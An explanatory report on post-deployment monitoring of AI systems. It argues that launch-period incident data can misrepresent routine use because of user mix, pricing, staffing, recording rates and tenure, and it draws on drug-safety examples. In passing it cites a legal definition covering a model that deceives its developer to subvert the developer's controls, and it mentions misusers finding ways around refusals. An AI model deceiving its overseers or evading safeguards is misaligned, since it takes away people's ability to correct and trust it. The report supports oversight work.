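# Unrepresentative conditions during early deployment and AI safety monitoring

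## What early monitoring data can and cannot show

Post-deployment monitoring means watching an AI system after its release to learn how people use it, where it fails and who is harmed. AI companies do most of it because they hold the logs. Regulators, researchers and journalists work with whatever other data they can get. Tests before release are not enough because they mostly run in controlled settings that leave out real-world dynamics, as Rao, Keller and colleagues point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). The EU has written monitoring into law through its AI Act, which defines a "post-market monitoring system" as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from use, in order to spot any need for immediate correction or prevention (European Commission, *Article 3*).

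A company that must decide six weeks after release whether to drop a waiting list or relax a filter has only six weeks of monitoring data, and those weeks may be unrepresentative. The first users may differ from later ones, the price may be introductory, and engineers may be watching more closely than they will in a year. The launch window is the period after release in which users, prices, staffing or access still differ from routine use, meaning the later conditions that the decision is about. This period has no fixed length. A free chatbot open to everybody might leave its launch window within weeks, while a system behind an invitation list stays in it for as long as the list lasts. It is hard to know how well launch-window records predict harm and misuse in routine use.

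### What counts as an incident, and as misuse

Definitions of an AI incident differ, mainly on whether harm must have occurred. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of documented cases, also includes near harms. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count it as a near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard contained the event.

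Laws tend to define incidents more narrowly. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires actual harm: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most capable models, also mostly requires harm, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note one exception in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. If a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, that counts as a critical safety incident if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The same first month can therefore have no incidents under one rule and several under another, whether or not launch conditions were representative. Sidhu and colleagues also list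 as an open problem whether a fault that recurs in a thousand conversations is one incident or a thousand.

Misuse is the use of a system to intentionally hurt, cheat or attack. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) distinguishes it from accidents and failures, where nobody intended the harm, and from security incidents, where the AI system is itself the target. A fabricated video of a real person, made for a scam, is misuse even if the generator worked as designed. If a company has added guardrails, a harmful request that gets past them is also a security failure. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader and covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, malicious or not. The intentional sense is the useful one for studying launches, because people who intend harm look for weaknesses, unlike people who misread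 the instructions.

### Where the records come from

Usage logs are the company's own record of what people typed and what the system answered. Companies run classifiers over them, programs that label content as harmful or harmless. Sidhu and colleagues describe a layered approach in which fast filters act during the conversation, slower and more expensive ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures that the fast filters may miss. Anthropic's tool Clio instead uses AI assistants to sort millions of conversations into broad patterns of use, so that no human reviewer has to read the raw text (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

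Logs give a company a good idea of how much its model was used, but little information about the consequences. For example, a log may contain a request for a persuasive letter, but it will not show that a pensioner sent money because of it. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anybody with the hardware can run it privately. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that this makes it difficult to collect usage data at scale.

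User reports arrive through complaint forms, safety email addresses and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Other fields have long relied on such reports. The practice is usually called adverse event reporting in medicine and incident reporting in transport, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A spontaneous report is a report of suspected harm that somebody sends in voluntarily, with no count of the people exposed. Ten such reports could come from ten thousand users or from ten million, so they can't show how common the harm is.

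Staff investigations start with an alert or a complaint. Investigators discard false positives, rate the severity of the remaining cases and try to reconstruct what happened. Their work provides detail that no classifier does, but the number of cases they finish depends on how many people the company assigns to them.

Press-based databases collect incidents that become public. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies AI-related events, and language models sort these into actual harms, potential harms and unrelated stories. The monitor adds articles to an event for four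 days. Later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a story that runs for weeks can be counted more than once. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are probably only a subset of the incidents and hazards that occur. Atherton and McGregor state that a lack of records in the AI Incident Database is no evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents.

Stein and colleagues want governments to link company logs with press databases, because each lacks information the other has. The logs give good information about the amount of use but little about harm, and the databases contain reports of harm without data on how much use lay behind them.

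### What a count is made of

Three quantities decide how many incidents end up on record. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in sessions, users, miles or patients. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone reports them. The recording probability is the chance that somebody notices a harmful event and that it enters the records. Multiplied together they give the expected count:

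recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a raw count combines all three. A hypothetical system shows how badly this can mislead.

| | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (sessions) | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harm rate (per million sessions) | 20 | 10 |
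| Harmful events | 20 | 100 |
| Recording probability | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 10 |

Total harm rose fivefold, from 20 events to 100, while the number of recorded incidents stayed the same. Per million sessions, recorded incidents fell from 10 to 1, which suggests a tenfold improvement, but the true rate of harm only halved. Dividing by exposure corrects for the growth in use but not for the drop in recording. Because the share of events recorded had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, the recorded rate overstates the improvement by a factor of five.

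The recording probability is especially suspect because it is the product of several probabilities. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with the AI system and tell the company or a journalist, and whoever hears of it has to log it. If each of these four steps succeeds 60% of the time, about 13% of harmful events are recorded. If each succeeds 80% of the time, about 41% are recorded, so the count would roughly triple even if the amount of harm stayed the same. A company can also increase the count without any change in harm by lowering the threshold at which a classifier raises an alert.

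The measured rate of harm depends on the unit of exposure. A one-line question and an AI agent's nine-hour job may each count as one session, so a shift towards long jobs can raise harm per session while harm per hour stays the same. The recording probability in the formula must be averaged over harmful events, not over sessions, which matters when the people most often harmed are the least likely to complain. The formula counts only true events, but real records also contain false alarms and unproven allegations, which add to the recorded total.

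### The argument from a quiet launch

"Few incidents at launch, so the system is safe in routine use" looks like a plain reading of the evidence. It needs six premises.

1. The users, and what they do with the system, are alike in both periods.
2. Harms have had time to appear.
3. People who want to misuse the system have had time to learn how.
4. Recording is steady.
5. The protection that staff provide at launch will last.
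6. The system itself is unchanged.

A false premise can make the system look safer at launch than it will be in routine use, which gives false reassurance, or less safe, which raises a false alarm.

If the premise about time is wrong, the error can really only make a system look safer than it is, because the early record will be missing harmful events. Wrong advice about a medicine may cause harm the same day, but faulty code can sit in a product for a year before it breaks anything, and a habit of relying on a chatbot for company takes time to form. Once a harmful event has happened, there is also a reporting delay before it enters the records.

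People who want to misuse the system also need time to learn what it can do, find ways around its refusals and share their methods. Low misuse before then is falsely reassuring because it is temporary. But early misuse could instead be unusually high if launch publicity attracts many people trying to break the system, and it could then fall if the company fixes the weaknesses they find.

Staff protection also tends to make early data look reassuring. Extra reviewers, tight usage limits and same-day fixes all hold the harm rate down, and it can rise again when the company withdraws them. It is hard to tell from incident records how much harm these measures prevented. Under the AI Incident Database's rule on near harms, an event usually doesn't count as an incident if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If protection instead improves with practice, the launch figures will overstate later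 harm.

The other three premises can fail in either direction, and there is no strong reason to expect one direction before looking at the particular launch. For example, early customers who are experts and check every answer will come to less harm than the general public, while those who signed up to provoke the system will produce more. Tenure, meaning how long a user has been using the system, also starts at zero for everyone at launch, and beginners make mistakes that practised users avoid. The overall harm rate can change a lot when the mix of users changes, even if each user's risk stays the same. Suppose one group suffers 5 harms per million sessions and another suffers 50. If the safer group accounts for 90% of sessions, the average is 9.5 per million. If it accounts for half, the average is 27.5.

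Unsteady recording is the most awkward case because it can mislead in both directions. If journalists and staff pay unusual attention to a new system, its recording probability starts high, and the launch count raises a false alarm when compared with that of an older product whose problems no longer make news. Months later, attention fades, fewer problems are reported, and the system seems to have improved more than it has, as happened in the invented example. Recording can also start low if the complaint form or the classifiers are not ready on the first day, and then the launch looks quiet partly because problems went unrecorded. Companies may also change their own recording on purpose. Tamkin and colleagues describe using Clio to look for unknown problems during critical periods such as launches of new capabilities, which is sensible but makes a launch less like an ordinary month.

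Companies keep updating AI systems after launch. Launch data overstate the later harm rate if a fault has since been fixed, and can understate it if the system has gained a new tool or a longer memory. Atherton and McGregor caution that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name, so incident records that name the same product may involve different systems. The AI Act's category of "substantial modification" covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the provider's initial conformity assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. An update could therefore change the harm rate without counting as a substantial modification.

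Changes after launch may have opposite effects on harm that cancel out, leaving a forecast from launch data right by luck. When the effects all increase harm, they multiply. If the harm rate doubles as the users change and doubles again as the extra staff leave, while exposure grows tenfold, total harm is forty times what it was at launch.

These limitations weaken launch data more for some purposes than for others. A confirmed harm in the first week proves that the system can cause that harm, regardless of who the users were or how many people were watching. Inferring that the system is safe because no harms were recorded, however, requires the six premises.

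### Small samples, drift and tests before release

An unrepresentative launch window is easy to confuse with having too little data. Chance alone makes small counts uncertain. If incidents occur independently, a count of 10 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected count of about 5 to 18. If those 10 incidents were recorded over 1 million sessions, and half of all harms are recorded, the harm rate is between roughly 10 and 37 per million sessions. When 3 records are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%, so zero records in 1 million sessions rule out, at 95% confidence, more than about 3 recorded incidents per million. If half of all harms are recorded, that limit is equivalent to about 6 harms per million.

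More data reduces this kind of uncertainty. A hundred million launch sessions with no recorded harm would lower the ceiling from 6 harms per million sessions to 0.06. But that ceiling would apply only to launch users under launch staffing, so even a very large launch can leave a company with a precise estimate that doesn't cover later users or staffing.

Drift is change that sets in later, when people start making new kinds of requests or the world around the system shifts. Launch data could be a fair sample of the first year's routine use and still be out of date by the third. A company can often plan for the end of the launch window because it knows in advance when the introductory price will end and when the extra reviewers will go back to their old jobs. Drift has no scheduled start, so the company can catch it only by continuing to monitor.

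Tests before release are also limited because most testers are not real users pursuing their own ends. Launch data partly fix this, since the users and their purposes are real, even if their mix and the conditions differ from those of routine use. Trials with volunteers fall between the two. The AI Act allows temporary "testing in real-world conditions", which does not count as placing a system on the market if it meets the Act's requirements. Such a trial happens before the legal launch, and its few consenting, closely watched participants may resemble routine users even less than the first paying customers do.

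## Who uses a system at launch and how prices and access rules change the mix

A product's first users are not a random sample. Some follow AI news and sign up on the first day, some get an invitation, and some come because the first months are free. The user mix, meaning the shares of exposure that come from different kinds of user and use, therefore changes as the product spreads, and the average harm rate can change with it. Experience with medicines gives clear reasons to doubt that early users are always the capable ones, and therefore that launch data will always look too good.

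### Patients who get a new medicine first

Channelling means steering a new product towards people whose risk differs from that of other users. Doctors often do this for sensible reasons. If they expect a new painkiller to be gentler on the stomach, they will prescribe it to patients with stomach trouble. Those patients bleed more often than others whichever painkiller they take, so the new one can look more dangerous than it is.

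This may have happened with COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers launched around 1999. Randomised trials had confirmed that they did less damage to the stomach and gut than traditional anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, yet they were the suspected cause of harm in many spontaneous reports. In *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, Moride, Ducruet and colleagues (2005) used records from Quebec's public drug plan for 2000 to check whether patients on the two types of drug were comparable. In this case–control study, the cases were people who had received a COX-2 inhibitor (42,422 on celecoxib and 25,674 on rofecoxib), and the controls were 12,418 people on traditional painkillers. The researchers compared how common the known risk factors for upper gut bleeding were in each group.

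Patients at higher risk were more likely to get the new drugs. With other characteristics held equal, the odds of receiving a COX-2 inhibitor instead of an older painkiller were 4.2 times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those under 55. They were 1.5 times as high for women as for men, and 1.6 times as high for patients who had previously received stomach-protecting drugs.

Differences like these can reverse a safety comparison. Suppose an older painkiller causes 2 bleeds per 1,000 low-risk patients and 20 per 1,000 high-risk patients, and a new one halves both rates. If a fifth of the older drug's patients are high-risk, it causes 5.6 bleeds per 1,000 patients overall. If 70% of the new drug's patients are high-risk, it causes 7.3 per 1,000, so it appears more dangerous even though it is safer for both groups.

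Moride and colleagues measured who received the drugs but not who bled, so it is unknown how far this distorted the real reports. They also lacked data on smoking and drinking, which affect both bleeding and prescribing. Pharmacia, which sold celecoxib, funded the study and employed one of the researchers, and it had an interest in the finding that early comparisons were unfair to the new drugs. A British study had found a similar pattern, but a study of elderly Americans had found that many patients with no risk factors were receiving the new drugs.

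Moride and colleagues compared prescriptions for two painkillers in Quebec, and concluded that order of market entry did not predict the differences between products and that other factors, such as marketing, play a major role. Quebec's plan began paying for celecoxib in July 1999 and for rofecoxib in April 2000. Older age predicted celecoxib prescriptions more strongly, as would be expected if channelling were strongest for the first product in a class. But most of the other differences between the two drugs could have been chance, and celecoxib also went more often to patients who had long taken such painkillers. Those patients tend to be at lower risk, since people who tolerate the drugs badly have already stopped. A comparison of only two products is weak evidence for any general rule about launch order, including the conclusion that it does not predict these differences.

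*Factors affecting the uptake of new medicines* (Lublóy, 2014) reviewed 35 studies of prescription data and found that doctors who prescribe new medicines early tended to have younger, better-off or sicker patients. Younger and better-off patients would usually make a medicine's early record look better than its later one, while sicker patients would make it look worse. A regulator also couldn't study early prescribers once and then adjust for them, because a doctor who is quick to adopt one drug may be slow with another.

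### Frequent users in short tests

Software companies have a related problem even when the population of users stays the same. They usually test a product change with an A/B test, which shows the change to a random share of users for a few days or weeks. Frequent users are more likely to turn up during the test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, call the resulting error heavy-user bias.

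In their example, a website has 200 users. Half of them visit every day, and each of the others has a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes about 150 people: the 100 daily users and roughly 50 of the others. Daily users make up two thirds of the test but only half of the population.

A longer test reduces the problem. Someone who visits on any given day with probability *p* will appear at least once in *k* days with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.5, that is 87.5% after three days and over 99% after a week, by which time the bias in this example has almost gone. The bias shrinks more slowly on real websites because many people visit only once a month or less. Wang and colleagues show that with enough of these very light users, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, so doubling the length of a test only halves it.

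Their correction exploits this regularity. They leave out one day of the test, recalculate the result, repeat this for every day and average the answers. This average shows what a test one day shorter would have found. The corrected estimate is then:

*k* × (result from all *k* days) − (*k* − 1) × (average result from *k* − 1 days)

The correction removes the error completely if that error equals a constant divided by the number of days. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022, or about 7%, and the corrected one was off by 0.002. The correction did less well when the simulation included a novelty effect, which breaks the assumption that a user responds in the same way every day. In that case it reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013. Wang and colleagues report that on several real data sets, the corrected results were closer to those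 of long-term tests.

Whether heavy-user bias affects a harm rate depends on the unit of exposure. In the 200-person example, daily users account for 100 of every 150 visits on the first day and on every later day, so harm per visit is unbiased but harm per user is biased. The choice of unit can greatly change the results for the same product, as it does for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the average engineer at the outside organisations studied produced 26.8% of their AI output with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT. Codex's share of these engineers' pooled AI output was 88.3%, because the people who used it produced much more.

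The correction also assumes a fixed group of users, some of whom have yet to show up. When a new product launches, many of its later users haven't signed up yet, so reshuffling the days of the first fortnight can't reveal how they will behave.

### How the users of AI chatbots changed

ChatGPT's early users were mostly men. In early 2023, a few months after the launch, around 80% of weekly users had traditionally male names (Harvard Gazette, 2025). The share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025 (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). Both sets of figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which also found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

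ChatGPT's user mix was still changing in 2026. People who mainly write in a language other than English now make up over half of active users, and user numbers have grown fastest in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Users over 35 gained share in the first quarter, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), and their share of messages in France and Czechia rose by more than ten percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Changes this long after launch are better described as drift, but they show that the user mix does not necessarily settle once the first excitement is over.

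The subjects of conversations also changed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with Chatterji and colleagues' paper, found that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan at first used ChatGPT outside work mostly for help with writing and technical problems, and later more for practical guidance and information. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that use broadened to include more reflective and personal conversations, although ordinary tasks remained common. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) traced the histories of individual users, who began with a narrow set of uses and gradually raised more sensitive subjects, including their physical and mental health. This is the most worrying version of the trend for safety monitoring, because a launch month full of coding questions provides little evidence about conversations with people in distress.

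The use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, changed noticeably within three months. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work therefore made up about 46% in both months. Winter holidays explain some of the drop in coursework, and a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. A Super Bowl advertising campaign in the same period attracted many first-time users, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The mix also depends on which days a company samples, since Anthropic (2026) found in its June edition that personal use jumps at weekends.

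Such changes come partly from new people arriving and partly from existing users changing their habits over time, and these two effects can work in opposite directions. On Claude, 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for those who had joined a year earlier, although Anthropic notes that the older group excludes people who joined and then stopped using Claude. Early adopters also differ by country. Anthropic (2026) found in its January edition that those in poorer countries tend to be technical users or students, so a launch in a new country may repeat a user mix that richer markets had long ago.

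Businesses that adopt AI early also differ from other businesses. Firms that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise early were larger and more productive than others and had already invested more in the skills and organisation that help a new technology work, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026). Such firms probably have the resources to check AI output more carefully, but they may also connect the AI to more important systems.

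None of these studies measured harm in each group of users, so they can't show whether launch data understated or overstated later harm. But the size of the broad shifts in use limits how much they could change the average harm rate. Suppose non-work use grows from 53% to 70% of messages, while the harm rates of work and non-work messages each stay constant. The average harm rate could then rise by at most 32%, if all the harm came from non-work use, or fall by at most 36%, if it all came from work use. This shift alone therefore couldn't double the harm rate.

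Small groups at high risk can have a much larger effect. Suppose people in a mental-health crisis account for 0.1% of sessions at launch and 1% a year later, and harm is a thousand times as common in their sessions as in others. The average harm rate would rise more than fivefold, while a chart of work and personal use would hardly change. Published statistics are weakest on such groups. For example, OpenAI excludes banned users and under-18s from the sample it uses to show how new users' habits develop. This is reasonable for describing ordinary use, but it leaves out banned users, who are the most relevant to misuse.

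### Free months, credits and flat fees

A promotional price affects who uses a system. In late 2025, three AI companies gave away paid plans in India. OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Go began on 4 November 2025, and the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the subscriber cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Google offered 18 free months of its AI Pro plan to customers of the telecoms company Jio, starting with those aged 18 to 25, as Analytics India Magazine reported. Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, gave a free year of its $200 Pro plan to customers of Airtel, another telecoms company.

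ChatGPT's daily users in India rose 607% in a year, to 73 million in December 2025, according to market data in The Star's *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025). India had more than twice as many daily users as the United States. The article links the jump to the free plans, but ChatGPT Go had been free for only about five weeks of those twelve months, so much of the growth may have come earlier. The figure for Google's Gemini is more useful because it starts when the Jio offer did, in November. Gemini's daily users rose 15% from then, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how many would have come anyway.

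India's share of Perplexity's daily users worldwide rose from 7% to more than a third after the Airtel offer, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India*. After such a large change, a worldwide harm rate measured before the offer is a poor baseline for the months that followed. The same article provides weak evidence that telecom bundles attract casual users. In November 2025, 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app daily, compared with 20% for Perplexity and 14% for Gemini. However, the apps differ in many other ways, and ChatGPT had a free offer too.

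Field experiments outside AI give mixed evidence on whether people who pay for a product use it more. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold a water disinfectant to households in Zambia at randomly varied prices and later tested their drinking water. Households willing to pay more were more likely to be using the disinfectant. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, offered bed nets to pregnant women in Kenya. Far more women took a net when it was free, and they were no less likely to use it than women who paid. Free access can therefore bring in more people, but they are not necessarily less likely to use the product.

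Prices also change how much each person uses the system. Under a flat fee, one more question costs nothing, so people have little reason to ration trivial or experimental requests. Credits that expire at the end of the month encourage people to use them up. When the company later charges by usage, long agent jobs are the first to look expensive. If people cut back on those jobs, and those jobs carry most of the risk, harm per session will fall even though the system hasn't improved.

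Free accounts are useful to people who expect to lose them. Suppose a scammer needs a hundred accounts a month because the company keeps closing them. At ₹399 each, they cost ₹39,900 a month, but during a free offer the scammer only has to sign up. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* (2023), by the security research group Unit 42, describes a gang that opened more than 130,000 accounts with cloud computing companies, many of them on free trials, to mine cryptocurrency. An AI company that requires a phone number or a payment card makes such schemes harder, so two offers with the same price can attract quite different amounts of abuse.

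The people who stay after an offer ends are not a random sample of those who came. In an invented example, heavy users have 30 sessions a month during a free offer, with 4 harmful events per million sessions, while casual users have 3 sessions a month, with 12 harmful events per million. When the offer ends, 60% of the heavy users and 5% of the casual users pay to continue.

| | During the offer | After it ends |
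|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Casual users | 900,000 | 45,000 |
| Sessions a month | 5.7 million | 1.9 million |
| Harmful events a month | 44 | 9 |
| Harmful events per million sessions | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Harmful events per million users | 44 | 84 |

Harm per session falls by about 40% and harm per user nearly doubles, although no individual's risk has changed. If heavy users were the riskier group, harm per session would rise instead.

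Real offers seldom end this cleanly. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that some Indian subscribers who tried to cancel ChatGPT Go were offered a price of ₹99 a month for three months. Others can return to the free plan, where they still appear in the logs but under different limits. A company could therefore wait a long time for a month in which everyone pays the normal price. It would do better to record which offer each account came through and compare the groups.

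No study seems to link promotional pricing to AI incident rates. The Indian figures count users rather than harms, and the field experiments concern products that people don't use for fraud. The case for giving less weight to data from a free offer rests on the mechanisms described here. The size and even the direction of the error remain guesswork until a company publishes harm rates by type of account.

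### Invited users and trusted partners

Access rules can distort the user mix more than any price. In an invitation-only release, the company picks the users. In a trusted-partner release, the users may be a few firms with contracts and security teams. Such releases include almost no lonely teenagers, careless beginners or fraudsters.

The staff of an AI company are an extreme case of such a group. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, compared the company's employees with outside users of Codex. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of the employees ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two thirds of the outside users never ran even two at once. The employees know the models well, share tips and have no usage limits. They would probably soon encounter faults that appear when several agents work on the same files, but probably not faults that mainly affect people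 who don't know what an agent can delete.

Insiders' use can still give an early indication of how others will use a system. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI's staff used Codex much as outside organisations did by June 2026, so staff may have run into problems that those organisations would meet later. This is a reason to keep insiders' records, but separately from everyone else's.

Codex also shows how the mix changes as access widens. Its first release, in April 2025, was limited and worked only through a command line, a text interface that suits programmers. OpenAI later added desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan. In the first half of 2026, the number of active users grew more than fivefold, with the fastest growth outside software development. Users also asked for larger jobs. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced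 person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Counting every request as one unit of exposure would hide that change.

A restricted release can also raise a false alarm. If the partners are security firms, they will request attack code for their work, and a classifier may flag a far larger share of their requests than of the public's. The firms may quickly report problems to the company through a named contact, while confidentiality agreements keep the same problems out of databases built from press reports. The company's count would then be high and the public count close to zero for the same weeks of use.

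A group missing from the launch data is harder to correct for than one that is underrepresented. If teenagers account for 2% of launch use and 10% of routine use, standardisation can give their records more weight, but if no teenagers use the system at launch, there are no records to reweight. Similarly, a robotaxi service that launches only on city streets produces no data about motorways.

A company that widens access in steps can keep tracking its original partners after the next group arrives. If the partners' harm rate holds steady while the overall rate jumps, the newcomers are the likely reason. If both rates rise, the company should suspect an update to the system or a change in how it records incidents.

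## New users, novelty and harms that take time

Even if a company tracks the same group of users from launch onwards, those users gain experience over time. People who joined on launch day have been using the system for exactly as long as it has been on the market. If their recorded harm rate falls over three months, they may have learned to use the system, the company may have improved it, or staff may have become less alert to problems. Data on this group alone can't separate these explanations.

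Users who join later help separate the effects of tenure from those of other changes. A company can compare the first month of people who joined in month four with the first month of the launch group. Tenure is the same in both, so any difference must come from something else, such as an update or a change in recording. The company can also compare the two groups during month four, when they use the same system but have different tenure. Both comparisons are imperfect because people who join later may differ from those who joined at launch.

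The harm rate can fall solely because the average user has been using the system for longer. Suppose 100,000 people sign up each month and nobody leaves. In their first month, 12 in every 100,000 users experience harm, and in each later month, 4 in every 100,000 do.

| Month after launch | Users | Harmful events | Events per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 16 | 8 |
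| 3 | 300,000 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 600,000 | 32 | 5.3 |

A warning issued at the end of the first month would appear to cut harm by a third, even if nobody read it. If a free offer then brought in a million new users in month seven, the rate would rise to 9 per 100,000, and the system would appear more dangerous.

### The first weeks on a new arthritis drug

A Japanese study of iguratimod, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, may have made this mistake. Japan approved the drug on the condition that its manufacturer, Eisai, monitor every patient who took it. The surveillance registered 2,747 patients between September 2012 and April 2013 and followed each for up to 52 weeks. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* (Shibata, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 2,666 who returned after their first visit. This is much better evidence than spontaneous reports, because the number of people exposed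 is known.

Adverse reactions per patient rose until about week 8 of treatment and then declined. The average rate after week 8 was 52% of the rate before it. Reactions per calendar month peaked at 179 in January 2013, although the number of patients under treatment kept growing until April, when it reached 2,108.

Shibata and colleagues attribute the fall after the early peak to safety warnings. In December 2012, after reports of serious bleeding, doctors received a caution about combining iguratimod with warfarin, a blood thinner. Over the next three months, the estimated rate of reactions per patient was 0.73 times that of the month before (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.90). In May 2013, doctors were told not to combine the two drugs at all and to watch for liver problems. The ratio after this second round of warnings was 0.72.

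The rival explanation is that patients were moving past their riskiest weeks. The counts for periods of about a month fit it quite well.

| Period | Patients | Reactions | Reactions per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov–13 Dec 2012 | 1,251 | 158 | 12.6 |
| *Warfarin caution* | | | |
| 14 Dec–13 Jan | 1,453 | 188 | 12.9 |
| 14 Jan–13 Feb | 1,757 | 153 | 8.7 |
| 14 Feb–13 Mar | 1,938 | 172 | 8.9 |
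| 17 Apr–16 May | 2,026 | 142 | 7.0 |
| *Warfarin ban, liver caution* | | | |
| 17 May–16 Jun | 1,914 | 99 | 5.2 |
| 5 Jul–4 Aug | 1,733 | 71 | 4.1 |
| *Stomach and gut caution* | | | |
| 5 Aug–4 Sep | 1,662 | 64 | 3.9 |

The crude rate did not fall in the first month after the warfarin caution, and the estimated fall in the paper's statistical model was only 7%. Warnings can take weeks to reach doctors, so this doesn't rule out an effect. But the rate also fell by about a fifth between the period ending in mid-March and the one starting in mid-April, when there was no new warning to explain it.

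Too few patients took warfarin with iguratimod for protecting them to explain much of the 27% fall in adverse reactions. A fall of that size is equivalent to preventing about 43 of the 158 reactions in the month before the caution, but only 40 patients took both drugs during the whole study, and 26 of them had any adverse reaction. The caution could have had a wider effect if it made doctors more careful with iguratimod in general, but the study did not measure this.

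A shift towards patients who had been on the drug longer could plausibly produce a fall of the right size. Suppose 90% of patients were in their first eight weeks before the caution and 40% were afterwards. If the rate halves after week 8, as it did here, the average would fall to about three-quarters of its earlier level even if the caution had no effect. These shares are invented, but the true ones must have moved in this direction, since the drug had been on sale for only about three months when the caution came out.

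The later warnings fit the same pattern. Registration closed in April 2013, so by the end of June no patient was still in the first eight weeks. The May warnings came while the last patients to register were still in that period, and they seemed to work. The August caution about stomach and gut problems came when the overall rate had almost levelled off, and the rate of those reactions did not change (ratio 0.99). Shibata and colleagues suggest that late warnings have less effect because the risky period is over. This is reasonable, but it also means that the rate was already falling when the early warnings were issued, which could explain some of their apparent effect.

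The best evidence that the warnings worked comes from liver problems. In the first month after the liver caution, liver reactions per patient fell by about half, while all other reactions fell by about a fifth. An effective warning should reduce the harm it describes more than other harms. But only 13 liver reactions occurred that month, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Comparing patients in the same week of treatment before and after each warning would settle the matter. The surveillance recorded the necessary dates, but the paper does not describe any adjustment for time on treatment. All four authors worked for Eisai, which had an interest in showing that its safety measures were effective. The warnings may have prevented some harm, but the ratio of 0.73 probably overstates how much.

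### When the people who are harmed leave

The decline after week 8 could have happened even if no patient's risk fell. People who are more susceptible to a drug's side effects tend to be harmed early and stop taking it, which leaves a less susceptible group behind. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 users have a 30% chance of harm each month, the other 900 have a 1% chance, and anyone harmed leaves. In the first month, about 39 people, or 3.9%, are harmed. By the sixth month, only about 17 of the susceptible users remain and the monthly rate has fallen to 1.6%, although each person's risk has stayed the same.

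Studies that begin with existing users can therefore be biased, as Tomlinson, Fogarty and colleagues explain in *Pharmacoepidemiology for nephrologists* (2017). Sometimes a drug even appears protective, as in studies of hormone replacement therapy and heart and blood vessel disease in women. The bias can also make a drug look worse than it is, because people who need long-term treatment may be sicker than those who take it briefly. Researchers who study side effects prefer new-user cohorts, which follow everyone from the first dose, to avoid these problems.

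Everyone is a new user at launch, so launch data have the advantage of including people who will soon leave. A snapshot of a chatbot's users a year later could miss most of those it upset or misled in their first week. The snapshot would be the right basis for predicting harm among the users who stayed, but it would understate the risk to new users.

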